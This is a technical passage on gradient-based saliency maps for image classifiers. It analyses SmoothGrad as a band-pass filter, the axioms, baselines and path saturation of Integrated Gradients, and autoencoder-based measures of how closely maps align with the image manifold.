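None of these results mention the image manifold, and a smoother score need not have a gradient that lies closer to it. An example with two coordinates shows what else is needed. Let *x* run along the manifold and *z* at right angles to it, so that the tangent space is simply the *x* direction, and let the class score be

$$f(x,z) = 2x + \frac{4}{w}\sin(wz)$$

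The second term is a fast ripple off the manifold. If $w = 40$, it never changes the score by more than 0.1, but it has a steep slope:

$$\nabla f = \left(2,\ 4\cos(wz)\right)$$

At a real image, where $z = 0$, the gradient is (2, 4). Its fraction in tangent space is $2/\sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 0.45$, so a ripple that hardly affects the score makes most of the gradient point off the manifold.

SmoothGrad replaces the second entry with its average over the noise, $4e^{-(w\sigma)^2/2}$. If $w\sigma = 2$, for example with $w = 40$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, this entry falls to $4e^{-2} \approx 0.54$. The first entry is the same everywhere, so it stays at 2. The fraction in tangent space therefore rises to 0.97.

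If the ripple in the score is replaced with a straight slope, so that $f = 2x + 4z$, the raw gradient stays the same, but every noisy copy now has that gradient too, so smoothing has no effect. If the ripple instead runs along the manifold and the straight slope runs off it, so that $f = (4/w)\sin(wx) + 2z$, smoothing removes the part of the gradient in the tangent space.

| Class score | Raw gradient | Fraction in tangent space | SmoothGrad ($w\sigma = 2$) | Fraction in tangent space |
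|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple off the manifold | (2, 4) | 0.45 | (2, 0.54) | 0.97 |
| No ripple | (2, 4) | 0.45 | (2, 4) | 0.45 |
| Ripple along the manifold | (4, 2) | 0.89 | (0.54, 2) | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad adds the same amount of noise in every direction, whether or not moving in that direction keeps the image looking real. Smoothing therefore aligns a saliency map with the manifold of realistic images only if the score's fast variation is mostly off that manifold.

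Two reasons suggest that real classifiers resemble the first row, though only measurements on them can settle the question. First, training constrains the score much less off the manifold than along it. Second, the noise moves an image only about $\sigma$ along any single direction, while a realistic change, such as shifting an object by a pixel, can alter many pixel values at once and move the image much farther. A score that changes gradually over such shifts would keep most of its slope under smoothing.

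The second row also has a rough counterpart in real networks. In the softplus experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues, SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's maps much less grainy but lowered the smooth network's expected frequency only from 0.202 to 0.196. On ResNet50, the expected frequency fell from 0.263 to 0.247. These figures measure how grainy the maps are, not how much of them lies in the tangent space, but they fit the idea that smoothing has little effect on a score with little fast variation.

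### Which variations survive the noise

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, extend this reasoning from one ripple to the whole classifier. A Fourier transform expresses a function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how quickly the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how fine a pattern is across the picture. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that features with fine spatial detail tended to be high-frequency in this sense too.

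Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its own frequency *w*, which is why a tiny but fast ripple can dominate the raw gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise then multiplies the wave by $e^{-(w\sigma)^2/2}$, which suppresses the fastest waves most. The combined factor is

$$w\,e^{-(w\sigma)^2/2}$$

This factor is small for very slow and very fast waves and largest at $w = 1/\sigma$, so SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter. For each value of $\sigma$, it emphasises variation with wavelengths around $2\pi\sigma$, rather than simply removing noise and leaving the signal. At 15% noise, this wavelength is 0.94 of the full pixel range.

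Maps of the same prediction can therefore conflict if they are made with different noise levels. For the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that changing the noise level can produce contradictory maps, and they show ImageNet examples that vary widely. Signed gradients have the same problem in the first row of the table, where *z* outranks *x* by 4 to 2 without noise, but *x* outranks *z* by 2 to 0.54 with it. Both rankings are correct, the first for the slope at the exact image and the second for the trend around it. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that people will be tempted to adjust the settings until the map shows what they think it should.

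Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to choose the noise level without leaving it to the user, both using squared gradients. One calculates the noise level whose band best matches the classifier's own frequencies. The other, SpectralLens, averages maps over many noise levels. Both make the results more consistent, but neither is designed to match human perception. They call a noise level "optimal" if it extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

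By the same analysis, the signed average can miss a pixel that affects the class score. Because the noise is symmetric, SmoothGrad depends only on the differences between $S_c(x+\epsilon)$ and $S_c(x-\epsilon)$. If a pixel already has the ideal value for its class, so that making it lighter or darker lowers the score equally, the differences cancel and the pixel stays dark in the map. Squaring the gradients before averaging would make it visible, but the smoothing identity would no longer hold.

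### Gradients taken far from real images

The word "neighbourhood" suggests that the noisy copies lie close to the original image. In a space with this many dimensions they don't. If $\sigma = 0.15$, each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image moves by only about 0.15, but the length of the whole move is

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58$$

Nearly every noisy copy lies between 57.8 and 58.6 units from the original image, because random variation in the size of the noise averages out over so many pixel values. For comparison, an all-black image and an all-white one are 388 units apart. A SmoothGrad map is therefore an average over a thin shell around the image, with practically no copies from the space inside it.

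Nearly all of this movement is off the manifold. In Bordt and colleagues' synthetic digits, which have only 10 tangent directions, 15% noise moves an image about 4.8 units in total but only about 0.5 units within the tangent space. A person would still recognise most photographs at this noise level, but an ordinary classifier has probably seen few images this noisy in training. Its gradients on noisy images may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats clean photographs.

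In the two-coordinate example this did no harm, because the slope along *x* was the same for every value of *z*. In a real network, the slope in one direction usually depends on the position in others. If the score were $f = 2x\cos(wz)$, for instance, moving off the manifold would change the slope along it, and smoothing at $w\sigma = 2$ would reduce the tangent entry from 2 to 0.27. The added noise can therefore erase the part of the gradient that describes realistic changes.

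Adding noise can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. At a noise level of 20%, a pixel with value 0.95 leaves this range in about 40% of copies. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 20% noise and 50 copies each. Every photograph produced out-of-range values, and 12.62% of all pixel values were out of range. Zhou and colleagues attribute the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps, however many copies one uses, to these values.

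Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel value its own noise level:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{m_i}{2.24}$$

Here $m_i$ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, and 2.24 corresponds to their recommended setting. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.045 for a pixel at 0.9, and zero for a pure black or white pixel. With this setting, at most 2.5% of a pixel's noisy values can fall outside the range.

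Zhou and colleagues show examples in which AdaptGrad's maps look cleaner and more detailed than SmoothGrad's. They also measured sparseness, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of a map's total. On VGG16, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561, and the order was the same on ResNet50 and Inception v3. SmoothGrad's maps were thus slightly less concentrated than the raw gradient's, although they usually look clearer to people. Zhou and colleagues accept that such metrics measure an explanation's quality only indirectly.

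AdaptGrad also uses less noise than SmoothGrad, so these results don't show that out-of-range values cause the remaining speckle. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's average noise level would be about 11%, against 20% for the version of SmoothGrad tested. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of noise. On handwritten digits, where most pixels are pure black, AdaptGrad adds almost no noise and should come close to the raw gradient. In one check on digits, Zhou and colleagues tested whether maps stay the same when a constant is added to all the data. AdaptGrad scored 0.3480, the raw gradient 0.3483 and SmoothGrad 0.3625.

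Staying within the valid pixel range is also a much weaker requirement than staying near the data manifold, since television static meets it too. If pixel values were spread evenly, AdaptGrad's copies of a 224 by 224 colour image would still be about 50 units from the original, compared with 78 for SmoothGrad at 20% noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues say their own framework has the same limitation, because independent Gaussian noise cannot take the shape of the manifold into account.

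## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients from a baseline to the image

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to divide a change in the classifier's output fairly among the pixels, without regard to how the finished map looks. They considered testing maps empirically, for example by scrambling the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the classifier's score. But the score can drop simply because the network wasn't trained on scrambled images. They could not think of a test that separated faults in the altered images from faults in the model or the method, so they wrote down rules for a fair division and looked for a method that satisfied them.

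Economists have a similar problem when several parties share the cost of a project. The total depends on everyone's demands together, and each party should pay a fair part. Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method from 1974, with pixels as the parties and the classifier's output as the cost.

Assigning credit requires a comparison. When people blame a fire on a cigarette, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cigarette. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline image that should contain nothing to recognise, usually an all-black one.

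### Rules for a fair division

Under the first rule, sensitivity, if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel value and produce different outputs, that pixel must receive a non-zero share. The raw gradient breaks this rule when the score has levelled off at the image. Guided Backpropagation also breaks it, because it passes nothing back through a ReLU that is off at the image.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same map if they give the same output for every input, even if their architectures differ. Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, don't meet it because they replace derivatives with differences over a finite step and pass these back layer by layer. The chain rule makes backpropagated gradients independent of the layers in between, but it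 doesn't hold for finite differences.

Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the class score of the image $x$ and that of the baseline $x'$:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Completeness puts the numbers in a map in the same units as the model's score. In a chemistry model that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Adding up the raw gradient over a region, by contrast, gives only the effect of brightening that region slightly. Completeness does little to constrain which pixels a map highlights, though, since a map that assigned the entire score difference to one corner pixel would satisfy it.

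Suppose swapping the values of two pixels never changes the network's output. Symmetry requires these pixels to receive equal shares if they have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also want a pixel that never affects the output to get nothing (the dummy rule), and the map of a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps (linearity).

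### The formula and a one-pixel example

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\left(x' + \alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the points on the line are the same photograph at increasing brightness.

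Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The gradient at the input is 0, so a raw gradient map would mark the pixel as irrelevant, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and

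$$\text{IG} = (2 - 0)\times 0.5 = 1$$

The pixel receives the whole change in the output. This is how the method deals with saturation.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Completeness provides a check, because the map should add up to the difference between the two scores. If it doesn't, the approximation needs more steps. In the one-pixel example, 20 steps give 0.90 and 300 steps give 0.993, against a true difference of 1 (counting the slope at the corner as 0). With many pixels the check is less strict, because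 errors of opposite sign can cancel in the total.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out and closed a gap in the original proof of completeness. The proof assumed only that the score is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere, which is not enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas's version requires a limit on how steep the score can be, which ordinary networks have, and a derivative at almost every point of the path.

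The second condition can fail. Max pooling uses the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no gradient where the two values are equal. With a black baseline and two equally bright pixels, the values are equal along the whole path, so the formula is undefined. When the pixels are almost equally bright, the shares exist but are unstable. The first pixel gets everything for the image (1, 0.99), and the second does for (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, proved more generally that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit on how much the map changes relative to a small change in the image. There is such a limit if the network's gradient changes smoothly.

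### Is it the only method that obeys the rules?

The division of the score among pixels depends on the route along which gradients are added up from the baseline to the image. For example, if the score is $x_1 x_2$, the baseline is black and the image is (1, 1), the two pixels' shares must add up to 1. Lerma and Lucas show that when the route is plotted in a square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the first pixel's share is the area under the route and the second pixel's share is the area above it. A straight line gives each pixel 1/2, while the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives the first pixel 1/3 and the second 2/3. Both divisions are complete, but only the straight line gives the two interchangeable pixels equal shares.

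Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that adding up gradients along some route is the only way to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also claimed that, of the methods that do this, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both claims.

The first claim relied on a theorem about cost-sharing, where higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Image classifiers don't meet these conditions, since a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter and Integrated Gradients maps contain negative values. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that without these conditions, the rules also permit paths that double back, which the theorem had excluded.

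Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. The symmetry rule applies only to pixels whose values equal each other in both the image and the baseline. For other pixels, the route can bend without breaking the rule, and they constructed such a route. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines for it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument by adding rules. Under one rule, no pixel may receive a negative share if moving pixels from their baseline values towards their image values never lowers the score. This excludes routes that double back. Another rule, affine scale invariance, requires the shares to stay the same when an input changes units, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Rescaling can turn any baseline into all zeros and any image that differs from it everywhere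 into all ones. Symmetry requires the route between those two points to be a straight line, and undoing the rescaling keeps it straight. Among methods that use a single route without doubling back, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that other sets of rules single out Integrated Gradients. One set includes proportionality, which requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's share is proportional to its size. They admit that this rule sounds more natural for investors than for pixels, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

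The original paper includes an example where two reasonable methods divide the credit differently. Let the score be $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline black and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path and so determines the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to Shapley-Shubik is the number of possible orders, which is 10,000! for a 100 by 100 image.

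Anyone who accepts one of the repaired sets of rules has a good reason to use Integrated Gradients to divide up a score. But none of these rules concerns the tangent space or what people recognise in a picture, so if the maps are closer to real images than raw gradients are, some other property of the formula must explain it.

### Averaging the gradients and multiplying by the difference

Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline is black and black has the value 0, that difference is the image itself, so Input × Gradient does the same multiplication without the averaging.

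Averaging the gradients can brighten an object that saturation had left dark in the saliency map. How much the map changes depends on the network. If a network consists only of ReLUs, max pooling and weighted sums, with no constants added at any layer, doubling an image's brightness doubles every score. The gradient is then the same at every brightness, so Integrated Gradients equals Input × Gradient. Most real classifiers add constants, so their gradients change along the path.

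Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients maps of ImageNet photographs with Input × Gradient maps rather than with the raw gradient alone. Both methods multiply by the image, so any difference between the maps comes from averaging the gradients. The researchers judged that Integrated Gradients better reflected each photograph's distinctive features, but they based this on a small set of examples.

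In a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, the gradient $w_i$ measures how much the score changes when pixel $i$ changes. Multiplying it by the pixel's value gives $w_i x_i$, the pixel's contribution to the score. Smilkov and colleagues accept this argument for multiplying, although they warn that it can copy edges from the photograph into the map.

Multiplying by the image can make a map look better aligned with the image manifold when the gradients are no better, as a four-pixel example demonstrates. Let the image be (1, 1, 0, 0), two white pixels and two black ones. Suppose that the only realistic change is for the white pixels to brighten or fade together, so the tangent space has the single direction $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Let the classifier's gradient be (1, 0.5, 1, −1). Its fraction in tangent space is

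$$\frac{(1+0.5)/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+1^2+1^2}} = \frac{1.06}{1.80} \approx 0.59$$

Multiplying by the image sets the last two entries to zero and leaves (1, 0.5, 0, 0). The part in the tangent space stays the same, but the whole map is now shorter:

$$\frac{(1+0.5)/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}} = \frac{1.06}{1.12} \approx 0.95$$

The multiplication doesn't change the classifier or its gradient. It only sets the map's entries for the black pixels to zero, although the score was at least as sensitive to them as to the white ones. It would also improve a map of random numbers, raising the chance level from about $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ to about $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, because only two of the four pixels can still be non-zero.

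Multiplication can also lower the fraction. Suppose the realistic change is a shift to the right, which darkens the first pixel and lights up the third. The tangent direction is then $(-1,0,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. A gradient of (−1, 0, 1, 0) lies entirely in the tangent space, but multiplying it by the image leaves only (−1, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the fraction from 1 to 0.71. Multiplying by the image should therefore help alignment where real images vary mainly in the brightness of bright regions, but it can hurt where dark pixels also vary. If Integrated Gradients is better aligned than the raw gradient, we need to compare it with Input × Gradient to find out which operation is responsible.

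Detail copied from the photograph can also raise a map's agreement with people. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) scored maps by how well they ranked the object's pixels, as marked by human annotators, above the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, the raw gradient scored 0.634 and Integrated Gradients 0.655. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, scored 0.610. On Open Images photographs, the edge detector scored 0.606, above both Integrated Gradients (0.557) and the raw gradient (0.505).

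### Black pixels and other baselines

Because of the multiplication, any pixel that matches the baseline gets a share of zero. With a black baseline, that includes the black pixels of a blackbird, an example from Lundstrom and colleagues. This doesn't violate sensitivity, which only covers pixels that differ from the baseline. The shares must still add up to the full difference in score, so all of it goes to the pixels that aren't black.

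*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares this to a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives no importance to a blood sugar reading of zero, even though that level would be fatal. Zero is a poor way to represent missing information because it can be a strong signal in the data.

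Sundararajan and colleagues say a good baseline has a class score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map for an elephant would contain traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both count as free of signal. The researchers note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is a reason based on appearance.

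Sturmfels and colleagues examined several alternatives on Inception v4:

- The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel value to whichever end of the range is farther away. No pixel can then have a difference near zero, but the baseline is a crude negative of the image and far from free of information.
- A blurred copy of the image removes detail in a way that people find natural. A pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so the map favours fine detail.
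- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some pixels will match their random value by accident and stay dark. Averaging the maps from many noise images fixes this.
- Photographs from the training set can also serve as baselines, again with an average over many of them. This variant is known as expected gradients.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

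If the baselines are copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, the calculation comes close to SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. Sturmfels and colleagues identify two differences. The averaged Integrated Gradients map multiplies each gradient by the noise instead of the noisy image, and it takes gradients all the way between the image and the noisy copy, whereas SmoothGrad takes them only at the copy. The first difference is substantial. In a linear classifier the noise averages out to zero, so with enough copies every pixel's share is zero, whatever its weight. The shares still add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines, because those two scores are equal in this case.

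Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines but did not name a best one. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the class score fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline can score better when the test resembles it. When they instead replaced a box around the map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps.

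Kapishnikov and colleagues' scores against human annotations also depend on the images:

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

Random baselines ranked first on photographs and last on retina scans, where the model detected signs of an eye disease linked to diabetes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that published maps state the baseline they used, and differences this large are a good reason to do so.

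### Noise gathered along the path

Integrated Gradients includes gradients from the part of the path where the score is still rising, which fixes the one-pixel example. But it also includes gradients from the parts where the score has levelled off, which make up much of the path on real networks.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the class score first reached 90% of its total rise. For Inception v3, this point was on average 28% of the way from a zero baseline to the image, across 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The remaining 72% of the path accounted for 10% of the rise. Yet the map from this later part, treated as a vector, was on average 2.5 times as long as the map from the early part. The full map was also closer in direction to the later map, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, compared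 with 0.63 for the early map (1 would mean identical directions).

A part of the path that barely changes the score can dominate the map because completeness only constrains the sum of the attributions. For example, suppose the baseline is black, the image is four white pixels, and the gradient along part of the path is (3, −3, 2, −2). The entries add up to zero, so the score stays constant there as all four pixels brighten together. But each pixel still receives a large positive or negative attribution, and if the map shows absolute values, all four appear bright.

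Miglani and colleagues then tested the two parts as maps in their own right. For faithfulness, they blanked out pixels from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom, and measured how far apart the two resulting score curves were. For stability, they added small perturbations to the image and recorded the largest relative change in the map. The results for Inception v3 were:

| Part of the path | Gap between curves (higher is better) | Change in the map (lower is better) |
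|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% of the rise | 0.284 | 0.534 |
| After 90% of the rise | 0.157 | 0.671 |
| Whole path | 0.249 | 0.571 |

The order was the same for ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The maps from the later part also looked noisier. Setting pixels to zero, the baseline value, may favor maps made with that baseline, but all three maps share this advantage, so it shouldn't explain the difference between them.

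The attributions also depend on which output is used. Miglani and colleagues used the class score. Using the softmax probability $P_c$ instead multiplies the score's gradient by $P_c(1-P_c)$ and adds terms for the other classes. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so it can reduce the contribution of the flat part of the path when the network is very confident. Miglani and colleagues warn that using the probability doesn't solve the problem in general.

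*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes the same point with an extreme example. For one image, the gradient at $\alpha = 0.02$ alone, where the image has 2% of its final contrast with the baseline, gave what the paper calls an excellent explanation, judged by eye.

Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the length of the gradient was about ten times the rate at which the score changed along the line from baseline to image, so most of each gradient pointed in directions irrelevant to that change. Gradients at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so these irrelevant parts accumulate instead of cancelling out. This may be why Mehrpanah and colleagues found Integrated Gradients about as grainy as the raw gradient.

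Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute the steep gradients to images very close to the path that have much higher or lower scores than the images on it. The images on the path are also unusual, and Sturmfels and colleagues point out that there is no good reason to expect them to belong to the distribution the network trained on. A black baseline produces dim photographs, a noise baseline produces photographs under static, and a training photograph used as the baseline produces something like a double exposure. The path from a black baseline to a uniform mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels is about 194 units long, more than three times the 58 units that SmoothGrad moves an image at 15% noise.

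Kapishnikov and colleagues replaced the straight line to test whether it is at fault. At each step, their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, looks at the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the image and changes only the 10% with the smallest derivatives, to try to avoid accumulating large, irrelevant gradients. The pixels' shares still add up to the difference in score between the baseline and the image, as they do for any path. Other methods bend the path in other ways, and *IG2* (2024) also optimises the baseline.

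In one test that didn't rely on human judgement, they followed a path from an image through two random points and back to the image. The same loop in reverse gives each pixel the opposite share, so each pixel's share should average zero over many loops. On Inception, the mean squared error was about four times as large for Integrated Gradients as for the guided version. Against human annotations on ImageNet, the guided version raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. On the retina scans it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, but when they forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, the score was 0.863.

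Combining Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, worked better on ImageNet than changing the path, with a score of 0.773. Adding the guided path as well raised the score only to 0.776, and Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two techniques probably remove the same noise. On the retina scans, smoothing reduced the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.833 to 0.637, and they suggest that sparser maps suit those images better.

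## How closeness to real images is measured

Two measures assess whether adding a saliency map to an image would produce another realistic image, which object outlines drawn by human annotators can't show. Bordt and colleagues measure the fraction of a map that lies in the tangent space, the directions in which an image can change slightly and still look real. Srinivas and colleagues measure the visual similarity between a gradient and the score of the data distribution, which is the direction in which images become more probable. Because there is no known equation for the manifold of natural images, both measures rely on a second neural network that has learned to reproduce images or remove noise from them.

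### Tangent directions from an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an image of *d* values into a code of *k* numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training makes the output as similar as possible to the input. If *k* is much smaller than *d*, the images the decoder can produce form a *k*-dimensional surface in pixel space, which is used to approximate the image manifold.

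A small change to one number in the code moves the image along that surface:

$$D(z + \delta e_j) \approx D(z) + \delta\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_j}$$

Here *D* is the decoder, *z* is the code and $e_j$ picks out its *j*-th number. The derivative has one entry per pixel value, so it is itself a picture. If the *j*-th number controls the slant of a digit, the derivative shows which pixels lighten or darken as the digit leans. The *k* derivatives span the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues compute them by backpropagating from each output value to the code, which takes 1,024 backward passes for a 32 by 32 greyscale image.

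The next step is to project the saliency map onto this space. The derivatives usually aren't perpendicular to each other, so adding up the map's projections onto each one gives the wrong answer. Suppose an image has three pixel values, the derivatives are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the map is (3, 4, 12). Separate projections add up to (6.5, 3.5, 0), which counts the shared direction twice. The correct projection is (3, 4, 0), the point in the tangent plane closest to the map.

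To avoid double counting, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, replace the derivatives with perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space. If these directions are the columns of a matrix *U*, the fraction in tangent space of a map *E* is

$$\frac{\lVert U U^{\top} E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

In the example, the fraction is 5/13, or about 0.38. The fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the map and the tangent space, so the raw gradient's average of 0.31 on MNIST32, the synthetic digits, corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees.

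Srinivas and colleagues proved a result about very weak random noise. It implies that, for the raw gradient, the squared fraction is the share of the output's expected squared change that comes from the tangent part of the noise. On MNIST32 this share is roughly a tenth, although only 10 of the 1,024 directions are tangent.

The fraction is the same for a map and its negative. It is computed from the signed map, whereas people are often shown only the absolute values.

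### Generated digits and reconstructed photographs

Bordt and colleagues made datasets in two ways. For MNIST32, they used the generative approach: they trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, drew random codes of 10 numbers and decoded them into new digits. Every image in the dataset lies on the surface formed by the decoder's possible outputs, so the tangent space is known exactly.

New digits have no labels, so Bordt and colleagues trained another network to label them. It reproduced the original labels of 96% of test images. To remove unclear digits, they kept each one with a probability equal to the square of this network's confidence. A digit labelled with 90% confidence had an 81% chance of being kept, and one labelled with 50% confidence had a 25% chance.

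Short codes rarely generate convincing photographs, so Bordt and colleagues used the reconstructive approach for CIFAR10, chest X-rays and retina scans. They passed the real images through an autoencoder and kept the reconstructions, with their original labels. The resulting surface is only an estimate of the manifold of real photographs, because a small change to a photograph's code may not produce another realistic one.

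The classifier learns from the autoencoder's output rather than from real images. The instructions for Bordt and colleagues' user study describe the CIFAR10 pictures as blurry, though a classifier still reached 94.1% accuracy on them. If an autoencoder can't reproduce the texture of fur, a map that marks this texture counts as off the manifold, even though real fur varies in this way. A decoder that produces blurry images probably also has smooth derivatives, which would favor smooth maps for reasons that have little to do with realism.

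The result can also depend on the particular autoencoder. Bordt and colleagues repeated the MNIST32 experiment ten times, each time with a new autoencoder, dataset and classifier. In one run, no other method seemed to improve on the raw gradient.

### What a random map would score

A random vector's squared length spreads evenly over all *d* directions on average, so a share of *k/d* falls in the tangent space. The chance level for the fraction is therefore about $\sqrt{k/d}$:

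| Dataset | Tangent directions (*k*) | Pixel values (*d*) | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | 10 | 65,536 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| Retina scans | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |

A fraction of 0.3 is three times the chance level on MNIST32 but less than 1.5 times chance on CIFAR10. The fraction also varies from map to map. On MNIST32, about 3% of random maps would exceed 0.14, so Bordt and colleagues look at averages.

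MNIST256 contains the same kind of digits as MNIST32, enlarged by an interpolation step at the end of the decoder. It has 64 times as many pixel values but still only 10 tangent directions. All the methods had lower fractions on the enlarged digits, so fractions measured at different resolutions aren't comparable.

For the chest X-rays, Bordt and colleagues give a chance level of 0.20, but the dimensions they report imply 0.35. The fractions they plot for this dataset lie between about 0.15 and 0.40, so many of the maps would be worse than random if the chance level were 0.35. The 0.20 figure would be right if the greyscale X-rays were stored as three identical colour channels, which is plausible because their classifier had been pretrained on colour photographs.

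*Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations* (Simpson, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It defines its measure as the square of the fraction but compares it with $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.22 on CIFAR10. The chance level of the squared fraction is $k/d$, which is 0.047. If the plots follow this definition, a map reported as worse than random may be better than random.

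The measure becomes less able to distinguish between maps as *k* approaches *d*. If *k* is 90% of *d*, a random map scores about 0.95, and if *k* equals *d*, every map scores 1. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best autoencoders for generating images need codes almost as long as the images. Lengthening the code therefore improves the images but makes the measure less meaningful. Researchers also have some choice in the code's length. For CIFAR10, Bordt and colleagues used 144 numbers and Srinivas and colleagues used 128.

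### The two parts of a map on MNIST32

On the synthetic digits, the orthogonal part of a map looks like scattered spots, while the tangent part follows the digits' strokes. In many of Bordt and colleagues' pictures, the tangent part also marks regions that plausibly matter to the classification. On a 3, for example, it is negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8.

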